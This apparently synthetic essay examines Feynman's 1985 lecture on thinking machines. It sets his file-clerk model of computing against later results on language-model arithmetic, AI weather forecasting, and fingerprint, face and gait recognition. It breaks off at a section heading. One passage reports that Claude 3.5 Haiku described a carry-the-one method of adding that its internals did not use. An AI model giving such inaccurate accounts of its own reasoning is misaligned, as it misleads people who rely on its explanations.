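# Richard Feynman's 1985 lecture on whether machines can think

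## The lecture, its recording and Feynman's work on computing

Richard Feynman (1918–1988) was an American physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize. He spent a good deal of his last decade working on computers, and on 26 September 1985 he gave a videotaped lecture about how they work. Afterwards he took two questions from the audience. One was whether there will "ever be a machine that will think like human beings" and whether it will "be more intelligent than human beings". The other was "Can computers discover new ideas and relationships by themselves?"

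Feynman said that machines would not think like human beings. On the second question, about intelligence, he wanted a definition before he would say more, and he answered largely with a story about EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a naval war game. He had first explained at length what a computer is, and his answers are hard to follow without that explanation because he keeps referring back to it.

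### The computer as a file clerk

Feynman started by complaining about the word "computer". "A computer does not primarily compute in the sense of doing arithmetic," he said. (HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*, a collection of programmers' remarks about the video, and Wailes's notes, *Richard Feynman (Physicist)*, both give this wording.) He described computers as mainly filing systems. People in the business called them "data handlers", and he thought that would have been a better name.

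Feynman pictures an office where a clerk looks things up in a cabinet full of cards. He then makes the clerk dumber and faster, as one commenter in HN Theater sums it up, until the clerk is so dumb that an electronic circuit can do his job.

The following example, which is not Feynman's, shows how that can work. A shop has one card per customer, and the owner wants to know how much the customers in Boston owe. A bright clerk needs only the question, but a dull one needs step-by-step instructions. He takes a card and compares the word on the "city" line with "Boston", letter by letter. If every letter matches, he adds the amount on the card to the number on his scratch pad. He then puts the card back and takes the next one, and when no cards remain, he reads out the number on the pad. He doesn't need to know what Boston is or what owing means. He doesn't even need to know how to add if the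 amounts are written in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. Adding two digits then takes only a table of four lines: 0+0 gives 0, 0+1 gives 1, 1+0 gives 1, and 1+1 gives 0 with 1 to carry. Someone who can look up that table and keep track of the carry can add numbers of any length.

At that point a circuit can take over. Feynman had described a suitable part, the NAND gate, seven weeks earlier in a Tokyo lecture whose text appears in *The Computing Machines in the Future* (2008). The gate has two inputs and one output, and the output is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The carry digit in the table is the reverse, 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a NAND gate followed by a second one that flips its output will produce it. Feynman told the Tokyo audience that enough of these simple elements, connected together, can do all computations.

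Teachers still use the file clerk to explain computers. In *Processor as File Clerk*, an entry in Notional Machines' catalogue of analogies for programming courses, the clerk stands for the processor, and a single instruction is one small action, such as reading something off a card. *The File-Clerk Model of Computing*, from the hardware textbook *Inside the Machine*, names the model after Feynman. It defines a computer, without requiring that it understand anything, as a device that reads, writes and erases numbers in different places. The computer's next action depends on its inputs, a fixed set of rules and everything that has come in since the last reset, and it continues until a preset condition stops it.

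The clerk needs a complete list of steps that a computer can follow without judgement, which Feynman calls a definite procedure and computer scientists call an algorithm. If somebody can write the procedure down, the clerk can carry it out, and the only remaining question is whether he can finish in time.

That worry is serious in chess, which Feynman reached about 44 minutes into the video. A clerk can play chess by search, generating many possible moves and comparing where they lead. One crude comparison is to add up the pieces left on each side. But the possibilities multiply quickly, and in most interesting problems there are too many to go through. A program then needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try first. They don't guarantee an answer.

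For other jobs, nobody can write the procedure down at all. Feynman had asked which file clerks a machine could not imitate without giving an answer, and he returned to the question in his first answer with the example of a clerk in a fingerprint department. That clerk's skill is pattern recognition, which means identifying a thing, such as a face or a fingerprint, although its appearance varies from one occasion to the next. A picture can be put into the machine as a fine enough grid of black and white spots, as in a newspaper photograph. The difficulty was working out what the "blind filing clerk system", as he called it, should do with the spots.

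### The recording and its transcripts

The YouTube channel Muon Ray posted the full video, which runs for over an hour, on 2 June 2012. In November 2019 a second channel, Lex Clips, posted only the questions and answers, and most people who know the lecture today probably know it from that excerpt. Technology Networks' *Richard Feynman* and Veisdal's *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) both date the event to 26 September 1985, as does an online library that lists the lecture as Feynman's *Hardware, Software and Heuristics* (1985). None of the three gives a basis for the date. Wailes has "1984?" instead, but no other date has better support.

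Even the lecture's title is uncertain. Muon Ray used "Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture". The Estate of Richard Feynman's list of recordings includes a video called "Computers From the Inside Out", with no date or place, and a blogger gave this lecture that title in *Computers from the Inside Out by Richard Feynman* (2012). The blogger may well be right, but the post is weak evidence because its description of the lecture matches the one under the YouTube video almost word for word. The descriptions in the online library and in Danaylov (2013), in *Richard Feynman on How Computers Think [or Not]* match it just as closely. All of them are copies of one blurb, so they cannot corroborate each other.

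No reliable source names the venue or describes the audience. Several commenters in HN Theater place the talk at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in Big Sur, California, and one of them pictures a New Age crowd. Esalen is a reasonable guess because Faustin Bray produced workshops for Feynman there every year from 1983 to 1986, according to the product description for PaperbackSwap's *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop*. But that description does not mention this lecture, and neither does Esalen's *Stephen Dubner* (2024), a podcast page that mentions a talk Feynman gave there in 1984. The Estate of Richard Feynman includes Esalen in the title of a 1983 video but not in the title of this one. The level of the talk suggests listeners with no background in computing.

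The transcripts are all unofficial, and they differ. Most of the differences are minor. For example, where Feynman describes a procedure for recognising a man called Jack, Veisdal's transcript has "a jacket". A difference that is mostly punctuation matters more, because it changes what Feynman predicts about chess. In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asks whether machines are better players "than any human being possibly can be" and replies "Yes", someday, which is a flat prediction that machines will pass every possible human player. In Veisdal's version, the question ends at "any human being" and the reply begins "Possibly can be, yes", which is a hedge. Both versions go on to say that machines already beat most people.

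The last line of the second answer also varies between sources. *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* has machines showing the necessary weaknesses "of intelligent machines", while Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* has "of intelligence". The second version is the more interesting claim because it would also apply to people.

An AI arranged the 2025 text, added the headings, and ended it with a summary that Feynman never spoke. The text is a useful guide to the order of his points. Readers can check its wording of the first answer against Veisdal's transcript, but that transcript stops before the second question, so exact phrases from the second answer are less reliable.

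### The Tokyo lecture

Feynman had covered much of the same ground on 9 August 1985 in his Nishina Memorial Lecture at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, which has a published text that can be quoted. The Nishina Memorial Foundation holds the copyright, and a 1998 collection, *Feynman and Computation*, reprints the text. A year later the collection's editor, Tony Hey, still called the talk "little-known" (Hey (1999), in *Richard Feynman and computation*). The printed text has errors of its own, such as "universal commuters" for "universal computers".

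Feynman opened the prepared part of the lecture by listing important subjects he would leave out. The first was the effort to build smarter machines that people could deal with more easily. People often called this artificial intelligence, he said, "but I don't like that name", and he added that the unintelligent machines might do even better. He then spoke about hardware, covering how to run many processors at once, waste less energy, and make the parts smaller, down to a single atom per binary digit. He used the filing cabinet comparison here too, complaining that in an ordinary computer one central processor works very hard while the memory sits like a huge cabinet of cards that hardly anyone uses.

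A listener then asked whether his computers had anything in common with the nervous system, which returned the discussion to artificial intelligence. Feynman's reply includes the comparison with birds and cheetahs that he used again in September, the test of repeating a string of digits, the difficulty of recognising a face, and the chess program that plays by trying a great many moves. It also includes material missing from the September answers, such as a remark on why the board game Go was so much harder for machines. Given the overlap, the September answers seem to be views he had already worked out rather than improvised.

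### Feynman's work on computing, and AI in 1985

Feynman was not a professional computer scientist, as Hey points out, though he had been involved with computing for forty years. At Los Alamos, during the wartime atomic bomb project, he took over a group that ran IBM adding, multiplying and sorting machines. The group had finished three calculations in the previous nine months. Under Feynman it finished nine in three months, by working on two or three problems at once.

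In the autumn of 1981 Feynman began teaching a Caltech course called The Physics of Computation with John Hopfield, a physicist who had turned to models of the brain, and Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design. Accounts of the course differ sharply. Hopfield remembered the first year, when Feynman was in hospital with cancer, as "a disaster". The physicist Michael Douglas visited in the spring of 1983 and heard about Feynman's quantum computer, Mead's mixture of digital and analogue circuits, and Hopfield's neural network. Douglas (2021), in *From Algebraic Geometry to Machine Learning*, calls the course and its three successors arguably one of the seminal events in the history of computer science. One successor was Feynman's own course on what computing machines can and cannot do, which he developed with help from Gerald Sussman, an AI researcher visiting from MIT. Feynman was still teaching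 it in the 1985–86 academic year.

Feynman also had a consulting job at Thinking Machines. In the spring of 1983 Daniel Hillis, then a graduate student at MIT, told him over lunch that he meant to found the company to build a computer with a million processors, called the Connection Machine. Hillis's *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* (1989) gives Feynman's reply as "positively the dopiest idea I ever heard". In a 2016 interview, *Richard Feynman and Thinking Machines*, Hillis says "kookiest" instead of "dopiest", so the quotation is probably approximate. Feynman signed on for the summer anyway. In terms of the filing office, the machine's design gives each small section of the cabinet its own very simple clerk.

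The processors have to pass messages to each other, and a separate wire between every pair of a million processors would take about 10<sup>12</sup> wires. The designers therefore planned to wire each processor to only 20 others and let messages hop from one to the next. A message whose path is busy has to wait in a buffer, and Feynman was assigned to work out whether the chips had enough buffers. He treated the circuits as if they were a continuous physical system and wrote differential equations for quantities such as the average number of 1s in a message address. He concluded that each chip needed five buffers. The engineers had calculated seven, and they ignored his answer until the chip turned out to be too big to manufacture. They then cut the buffers to five. The machine, by then a version with 64,000 processors, ran its first program in April 1985, five months before Feynman gave the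 lecture in the company's T-shirt.

Artificial intelligence had been one of the most controversial fields in computer science since the 1950s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The mainstream approach at the time was symbolic, meaning that programmers gave the machine explicit facts and rules. Its leading example was the expert system, a program that applies rules written down from human specialists. Japan's trade ministry had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers for what IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* calls "knowledge-based information processing". The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the announcement as a multibillion-dollar campaign for a machine that could think and talk. The project eventually cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million,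 according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, were unpopular. Hillis described studying them in 1983 as about as fashionable as studying ESP. One of Feynman's teaching assistants, Mjolsness (2022), in *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, recalls that the symbolic mainstream was also just entering an "AI winter" of shrinking confidence and money. Feynman favored neural networks and hoped to train one himself.

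## Why machines would think differently from people and still do better

Feynman's hope of training a neural network sits oddly beside his answer to the first question, that machines would not think like human beings. His reason came from engineering and had nothing to do with any limit on what machines can achieve. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Engineers try to make machines work "as efficiently as we can with the materials that we have".
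2. Computers and brains consist of different materials.
3. Different materials usually call for a different design. Someone who wants to go fast over the ground could copy a cheetah's legs, but wheels are easier. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.
4. So machines will not think the way people do, though they may do the same jobs better, as a car outruns a cheetah.

The examples in the third step show only that imitation is unnecessary. Feynman had claimed no more than that in Tokyo, when he said that nobody needs to understand a bird's feathers to build a flying machine. He also warned that an engineer may design a machine around his own theory of the brain, and it may work very well, but its success would not show how the brain actually works.

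In September he went further and said there was "no question" that later machines would not think like people "in that sense". That doesn't follow, because machines and animals sometimes share a solution when they face the same problem. Engineers build robots with legs for stairs and rough ground, where wheels are no good. Aeroplanes don't flap, but they have wings because they, like birds, have to stay up in the air.

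Feynman wanted machines to resemble people in some ways. Mjolsness recalls that the network Feynman dreamed of training would be "person-like" and female, with vision and language. "She" would master one skill after another, like a baby, while doting scientists put her lessons in the right order. Perhaps Feynman saw no conflict with his claim that machines would think differently from people, since "in that sense" seems to limit the claim to the machinery.

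### Whether trained networks resemble people

The argument also assumes that somebody chooses how the machine will do its job, as the designers of a car do. Engineers choose a neural network's layout and training method, but training determines the rest. Anthropic says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its Claude language models (neural networks trained to predict text) "aren't programmed directly by humans" and learn their own strategies. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether those strategies resemble human ones.

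Some evidence for a resemblance between people and models comes from an odd-one-out game, in which the player picks which of three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a rabbit, doesn't belong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also handles pictures. For each group, the researchers mapped the objects along 66 dimensions chosen to account for that group's answers. People could make sense of many of the dimensions, such as those for animals and fine-grained patterns. The models' maps closely matched the human map. They also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

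So the models sort objects much as people do, which is not very surprising because they learned from material people made. The study is weaker evidence of how they sort them, because the maps come from their answers. A map is also an imperfect picture of human judgement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts Tversky's 1977 argument that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. People more readily say that a son looks like his father than that the father looks like his son, but the distance on a map is the same in both directions.

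Alvy (2025), in *Richard Feynman en 1985 sobre por qué las máquinas nunca pensarían*, concludes that Feynman was essentially right, because current AI uses statistics, optimisation and huge amounts of data instead of biological processes. But that mostly restates the second step of the argument. To find out whether the processing differs, researchers have to examine how a machine carries out a task, and they have done so in detail for addition.

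### Recalling digits and adding numbers

As evidence that machines do better, Feynman used a digit-recall task. He read out fourteen digits and asked the audience to repeat them: 1, 7, 3, 9, 2, 6, 5, 8, 3, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3. He had first proposed something harder, repeating every other digit in reverse order, which gives 3, 2, 1, 8, 6, 9, 7. Most people can hold about seven digits in mind, so either version is too much for them. The file clerk puts each digit on a numbered card and reads out card 14, card 12, card 10 and so on. With 50,000 numbers, Feynman's figure for a computer, the clerk starts at card 50,000, and the job takes longer but is no harder.

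Language models can be surprisingly bad at finding an item by its position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists and asked which item was at a given position. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, could count the letters in a list of 20, but when it answered without written reasoning, it found a letter by its position from the start 84% of the time and by its position from the end only 16%. Reasoning first helps larger models a lot, and raised one model's accuracy from 63% to 94%. Feynman's comparison is right about computers, whose hardware can fetch any card by its number, but it can fail for a program running on one, such as a language model, which has to learn from examples how to find a position.

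Feynman said that nobody would ever make machine arithmetic more like human arithmetic, which is slow and "full of errors", because that "would be going backwards". Open Culture repeats the point by asking why anyone would want such a calculator. Probably nobody did, but the machines that engineers built to handle language also make arithmetic errors.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, which gives an answer near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. Combining the two results gives the model's answer, 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition,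 but the researchers found no such procedure inside the model.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also became active where nobody had asked for a sum. One case was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting from 1959, volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that it uses the entry to work out the year. People also know one-digit sums by heart, and many estimate, but schools don't teach anyone to do both at once and combine the results.

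The machines' mistakes also only partly resemble people's. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Many of the errors were carrying mistakes that a teacher would recognise, such as carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. In *Close enough?* (2026), accuracy in multiplication also generally fell as the amount of carrying rose.

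Other errors came from misaligning the two numbers, often by three places in models that read digits in groups of three. GPT-5, which reads digits this way, did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. A child would probably not add nine-digit numbers more reliably than eight-digit ones. Bie and colleagues call the overall pattern "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional", where "compositional" means reliably building a long sum from simple steps.

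The carrying slips look roughly independent, so a model that slips with probability *p* at each risky column gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. About a fifth of columns are risky, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them, and a model that slips 1% of the time gets such a sum right 86% of the time. A 1,000-digit sum has about 200 risky columns, and the same model would get it right only 13% of the time.

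By the autumn of 2026, models were making mistakes only on very long sums. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, set 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers up to 20 digits long. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their mistakes were among the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Gemini got about a third of those wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol fewer than a tenth. These results are not directly comparable with those of Bie and colleagues, who asked for just the answer, because Mohsenvand gave the models plenty of room to write out their working.

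Letting the model use a calculator removes most of the problem. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and its accuracy stayed much higher. The remaining errors came when it didn't run the program or miscopied the result. With this setup, the model decides what to calculate and the program does the arithmetic, like Feynman's fast, exact clerk.

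Some researchers have deliberately taught machines arithmetic the way people learn it. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned through GASING, a method for teaching arithmetic to children. The model mastered addition and subtraction first and division last. Its final score on new problems was above 80%, higher than those of several larger models.

Mohsenvand got further with pencil-and-paper methods, starting from a very small model that got at most 23 of the 220 problems right. Mohsenvand trained it to look at one small piece of a written calculation at a time, usually a single column, and to give the digit and the carry. When adding two numbers, each number contributes a digit or a blank to the column, with or without a carry, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible columns. All the procedures together need only 2,446 such views. A model that gets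 every view right will solve problems of any length correctly, provided the ordinary program moving it around the page is correct. The trained model got all 2,446 views right and then solved all 220 problems.

It is still slow, typically taking two seconds for a sum of up to 20 digits. Feynman was talking about the computer's own arithmetic, and he is still right about that. Nobody has made those circuits work more like people, and language models depend on them for every word they produce. But language models themselves improved with a more human method.

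### The standard people set for machines

Feynman complained that people want a machine to be "better than anybody, not just better than us". When a chess program beats them, they ask how it would do against the masters. He thought people imagine themselves equal to the masters in everything. They also keep looking for one thing they can still do better than the computer.

Veisdal connects this with the "AI effect", which he illustrates with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that nobody calls something AI once it works. McCarthy's complaint is about what people call AI, but Feynman objects to comparing one machine with the best chess player at chess and the best mathematician at mathematics, a test no single person could pass.

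Whether the complaint is fair depends on why someone is comparing a machine with people. An ordinary person is a reasonable standard for judging whether a machine is intelligent at all, but a hospital deciding whether a machine should read its X-rays needs to compare it with a good radiologist.

Machines' arithmetic is now judged against calculators rather than people. Hardly anyone could add two 1,000-digit numbers on paper without a mistake, but GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors count against it because a calculator would have made none. Bie and colleagues write that AI systems can outperform experts at advanced tasks but "fail to keep pace with kindergartners" at simple ones. That seems too harsh, since the errors become common with long numbers and kindergartners don't add fifty-digit numbers.

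### Feeling and understanding

In his second answer, Feynman turned to people who ask whether a machine will feel good while it does something, or understand what it is doing. He compared this to asking whether it will be able to scratch the lice out of its hair, when it has neither hair nor lice. He thought such people take what a person achieves, add other things they like about being human, and require the machine to have all of it. He said machines' greater strength must have bothered people once but no longer does.

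This is a good reply if the question is about ability, because a chess move is equally strong whether or not the player enjoys it. But someone who asks whether a machine feels may be wondering how people ought to treat it, and the joke doesn't help with that.

Understanding is harder to dismiss because it may affect the results. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT and a friend of Feynman's, wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that a computer has to obey its commands "without any idea of what's happening". A clerk who works this way does well until he meets a case his instructions don't cover. When the shop wants to know what its Boston customers owe, a dull clerk leaves out a card that says "Bostn", while a bright one recognizes the misspelling and counts it.

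In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 77% on a set of basic number tasks when the numbers were of familiar length, but 40% when they were longer. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 82% to 50%. Ni attributes these drops to a weak link between numerals and the quantities they stand for, which would also explain why some models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

The figures don't fully fit that diagnosis. Every model did better on tasks about what numbers mean than on tasks that involve carrying out a procedure. Gemini 3 scored 86% with minimal reasoning and 85% with a large reasoning budget, though it used about 21 times as much text with the large budget. Writing out the steps made up for much of the weakness, roughly as one would expect from Feynman's comparison of a computer to a file clerk.

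Feynman could also answer that if understanding changes the results, we will see it in them, and he was willing to judge by results. He called human and machine arithmetic "fundamentally the same" because the numbers agree. But nobody sees all the results, and GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its right ones. Mohsenvand proves that when a model can read back its own earlier steps, as language models normally do, no finite set of tests can guarantee that it will always be right, because a model could pass them all and still fail on a longer calculation. The guarantee for Mohsenvand's small model was possible only because of what is known about how it works, so even someone who cares only about answers has a reason to ask how a machine gets them.

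### Weather forecasting

Feynman used weather prediction as an example of a job that machines would take over. As he described it, forecasters look through old records for similar circumstances and guess that the outcome will be similar. They also use the laws of physics to calculate how the winds will move, and add a certain amount of hocus-pocus. A computer can compare more cases, include more variables, and finish before the forecast is out of date. Feynman said machines might well forecast faster and more accurately than people someday, but they would be using a procedure that people had given them.

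Much of this was already under way in 1985. Weather services had been computing forecasts from the laws of physics since the 1950s, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had been issuing its own since 1979. Human forecasters interpreted and corrected the output. A physics-based system combines the latest measurements into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, known as the analysis. It then uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change. By a common rule of thumb, the useful range of such forecasts has since grown by about a day per decade.

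In February 2025 ECMWF began running the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on decades of past weather, daily alongside its physics model. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors for forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of warning. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but tends to underestimate their strength. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS uses a coarser grid than the physics model (31 km against 9 km), and the physics model is still indispensable for fine detail. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026.

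AIFS supports Feynman's point about old records, although it learns from them in training instead of looking up similar days. The physics model has kept improving, which fits his expectation about longer calculations, but it now trails AIFS on most measures.

His remark about the procedure fits the learned system least well. People supplied the training method and a few limits, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative, but nobody wrote down how to get from today's weather to tomorrow's. AIFS still depends on physics indirectly, because a physics model helped produce the records and each forecast starts from that model's analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a change to the analysis raised the old version's near-surface temperature errors by up to 20%, and that they had to retrain the system to fix this. ECMWF is also working on a system that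 would skip the analysis and forecast directly from observations, which Pinnington (2026) describes in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*.

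## Recognising people, fingerprints and positions in games

Feynman's main example of something people did better than computers was recognising each other. A friend can recognise Jane at once because she walks with "a certain kind of a wiggle", and can recognise Jack from far off and behind by the funny way his hair flips. Feynman said this was something people had "not been able to put into a definite procedure", or at least not one that ran at a reasonable speed.

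Feynman meant this as a description of 1985, not a permanent limit. He said in September that recognition was difficult for machines "at the present time". In Tokyo he said, "We do not know how to make computers do that, yet."

In a December 1959 talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), Feynman had already said that no machine could look at a picture of a face and tell as fast as he could even that it was a man, let alone that it was the same man as before, "unless it is exactly the same picture". He blamed a shortage of parts then. He thought computers with millions of times as many elements could make judgements and use experience to choose a better method than the one people gave them. By 1985 computers had far more parts, and he put more of the blame on not knowing the procedure for recognition.

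### Why matching pictures dot by dot fails

Feynman imagined someone suggesting that a machine could easily recognise Jack by comparing each new picture with lots of stored pictures of him. But the lighting, the distance and the tilt of the head are different every time.

A change in lighting alone can make the comparison fail, as these made-up numbers show. Suppose a picture has only two spots, one for each cheek, with a brightness from 0 to 10. In the stored picture, a lamp on one side gives Jack's cheeks the values 9 and 3. Today the lamp is on the other side, so the values are 3 and 9. The file clerk compares the pictures spot by spot and adds up the differences, which total 12. A stranger under the original lamp has the values 8 and 4, a total difference of only 2, so the clerk wrongly identifies the stranger as Jack.

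Distance and tilt move the features to different spots. When Jack steps back, his face covers fewer of them, so the clerk compares his ear in one picture with the wall behind him in the other. A program can correct for distance by enlarging the picture. But when Jack turns his head, his nose hides part of one cheek, and enlarging or shifting the picture can't restore it. Storing more pictures doesn't help much either. Ten kinds of lighting, ten distances, ten tilts and ten turns of the head make 10,000 combinations for each person, without counting changes in appearance such as a haircut.

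Researchers had made some progress on face recognition by 1985. In 1973 the Japanese computer scientist Takeo Kanade wrote a program that compared measurements of the eyes, nose and mouth instead of the individual dots in the pictures. It identified the right person 15 times out of 20 from photographs of people facing the camera.

### Fingerprints

Feynman's other example was the clerk in the fingerprint department. The same finger leaves a different print when it is dirty, turned or pressed harder. He said a computer could "almost" do the clerk's job, but called the comparison much too slow to be practical. He also said "I don't know where they stand". Police computers had already been doing much of the job for years.

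The FBI's criminal file covered about 15 million people by the early 1960s, according to *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, by Moses, Higgins and colleagues. Staff searched about 30,000 fingerprint cards a day against it, averaging 3.3 cards per person per hour, which would take more than 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts. In 1963 the FBI asked for help from Raymond Moore and Joe Wegstein, two engineers at what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

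Moore and Wegstein began by studying how human technicians compared fingerprints. Technicians look for points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and check whether these points are arranged the same way in both prints. The FBI therefore ordered a machine that could record the position of each point to a tenth of a millimetre, along with its direction. Wegstein wrote programs to compare two lists of points, and spent the next 15 years improving them to allow for effects such as stretched skin. The FBI received five production readers in 1975 and 1976.

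Prints from crime scenes are harder to match, because they are often partial and of poor quality. Minnesota started using a computer system for them in December 1978, according to the Minnesota Crime Control Planning Board. San Francisco tested competing systems on 50 prints from old cases, chose the one from the Japanese company NEC, and had it installed by December 1983. The next year, identifications from crime-scene prints rose tenfold. The computer wasn't the only reason, because the city had also set up a new crime-scene unit and told patrol officers to report every felony that might have left prints.

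California's statewide fingerprint system, Cal-ID, helped catch Richard Ramirez, the serial killer known as the Night Stalker, less than four weeks before Feynman's lecture. Investigators found prints in a stolen Toyota and fed them into a computer, which returned about 100 similar sets. Police then matched the prints to Ramirez, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laser Plays Key Role in Stalker Arrest*. The computer's search took minutes, according to *Crime and Fingerprints*, an editorial in the same newspaper that October. This was the first use of Cal-ID, which was not yet fully operational.

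*Computer Chronicles Revisited 56*, by the blogger smoliva, recounts a television report from the period on how Cal-ID worked. For each point in a print, the system counted the ridges between that point and its four closest neighbours. This count stays the same even when pressing harder pushes the ridges apart or turning the finger moves them. The computer could search 12 million prints at 12,000 a second, which takes about 17 minutes. It gave each print a score, and a person confirmed the final match.

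Feynman was out of date about searching fingerprint records by computer, though police still left the final careful comparison to people. Fingerprints are also an exception to his general point about recognition, because programmers had written a definite procedure for recognising them by finding out which features to compare.

Programs have since become very accurate. NIST (2026) ranks 22 of them on crime-scene prints, and the best put the right finger first in 99.3% of searches. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics, ROC improve rankings in NIST ELFT* describes the test set as 285 prints from the FBI, so the best program missed two. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reports that the company Thales has cut the miss rate to about 0.3% with full sets of ten rolled fingerprints.

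Some crime-scene prints are still difficult to match. In NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026), a program from the company Innovatrics searched a file of about 1.6 million people for the owners of 49 prints from the FBI's laboratory. It ranked the right finger first for 44. For 48 of the prints, NIST also ran the search without the picture, giving the program only the features that examiners had recorded, such as the positions of ridge points. It got 29 right, compared with 43 with the picture, so it evidently finds useful detail that the examiners' marks leave out. It probably learned to find some of this detail from examples, because the files that Innovatrics submitted include software for running neural networks.

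All these hit rates are for people who are in the file. When someone isn't in the file, a program can still return a person who looks similar. If NIST allows such false alarms in one search out of ten, the best program finds 98.9% of the people who are in the file.

### Faces and walks

Nobody ever wrote a procedure for faces that worked as well as the one for fingerprints. Training a neural network did work, and Google's FaceNet, from 2015, is a clear example of how. It turns a picture of a face into a list of 128 numbers. In training, it gets three pictures at a time: *a* and *b*, which show the same person, and *c*, which shows somebody else. If *f*(*a*) is the list of numbers for picture *a*, and so on, training adjusts the connections to make this true as often as possible:

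|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)|<sup>2</sup> + *m* < |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*c*)|<sup>2</sup>

The bars stand for the distance between two lists, and *m* is a safety margin. Two pictures of Jack must be closer together than a picture of Jack and one of a stranger. If moving the lamp changes the network's numbers much, the network will break this rule, and training will correct it. After millions of examples, the numbers depend mainly on whose face it is. The clerk can then subtract one list from another and report a match if the distance is small.

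A trained network is a definite procedure, since the computer only has to multiply, add and follow other simple rules to run it, but nobody wrote down how to recognise Jack.

In NIST's 2018 tests, the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a file of 12 million people, down from about 4% of searches in 2014. NIST attributed the improvement to neural networks.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and programs could judge whether each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The score was the chance of rating a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The typical student scored 0.68, and the typical professional face examiner, who had up to three months to do the work,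 scored 0.93. A 2015 program scored the same as the typical student, and the best 2017 program scored 0.96. Combining that program's ratings with those of a single examiner usually gave a perfect score.

Those photographs showed strangers, however, whereas Feynman was talking about friends, and people are much better at recognising faces they know. A fair test of his claim would ask participants to recognise people they had known for years, seen in bad light and preferably from behind.

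Face recognition also makes serious mistakes. In 2019 NIST found that many programs wrongly matched pictures of different people 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups than for others. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, which he hadn't done, after a program matched a blurry shop video with his driving licence photograph. As in the Ramirez case, the computer had supplied only candidates, and somebody still had to check them properly.

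Recognising Jane by her walk has turned out to be harder for computers than recognising Jack by his face. Programs typically extract the walker's silhouette from each video frame, and a network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, much as FaceNet does. In *OpenGait*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented a network that recognised people about 98% of the time in an indoor laboratory collection. That fell to 77% when the walkers changed their coats, and it was 65% on a collection of 4,000 people filmed in a supermarket. Later networks have done better on the supermarket videos, but a friend who knows Jane in any coat may still outperform them.

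### Feynman's neural network and the dispute with Sussman

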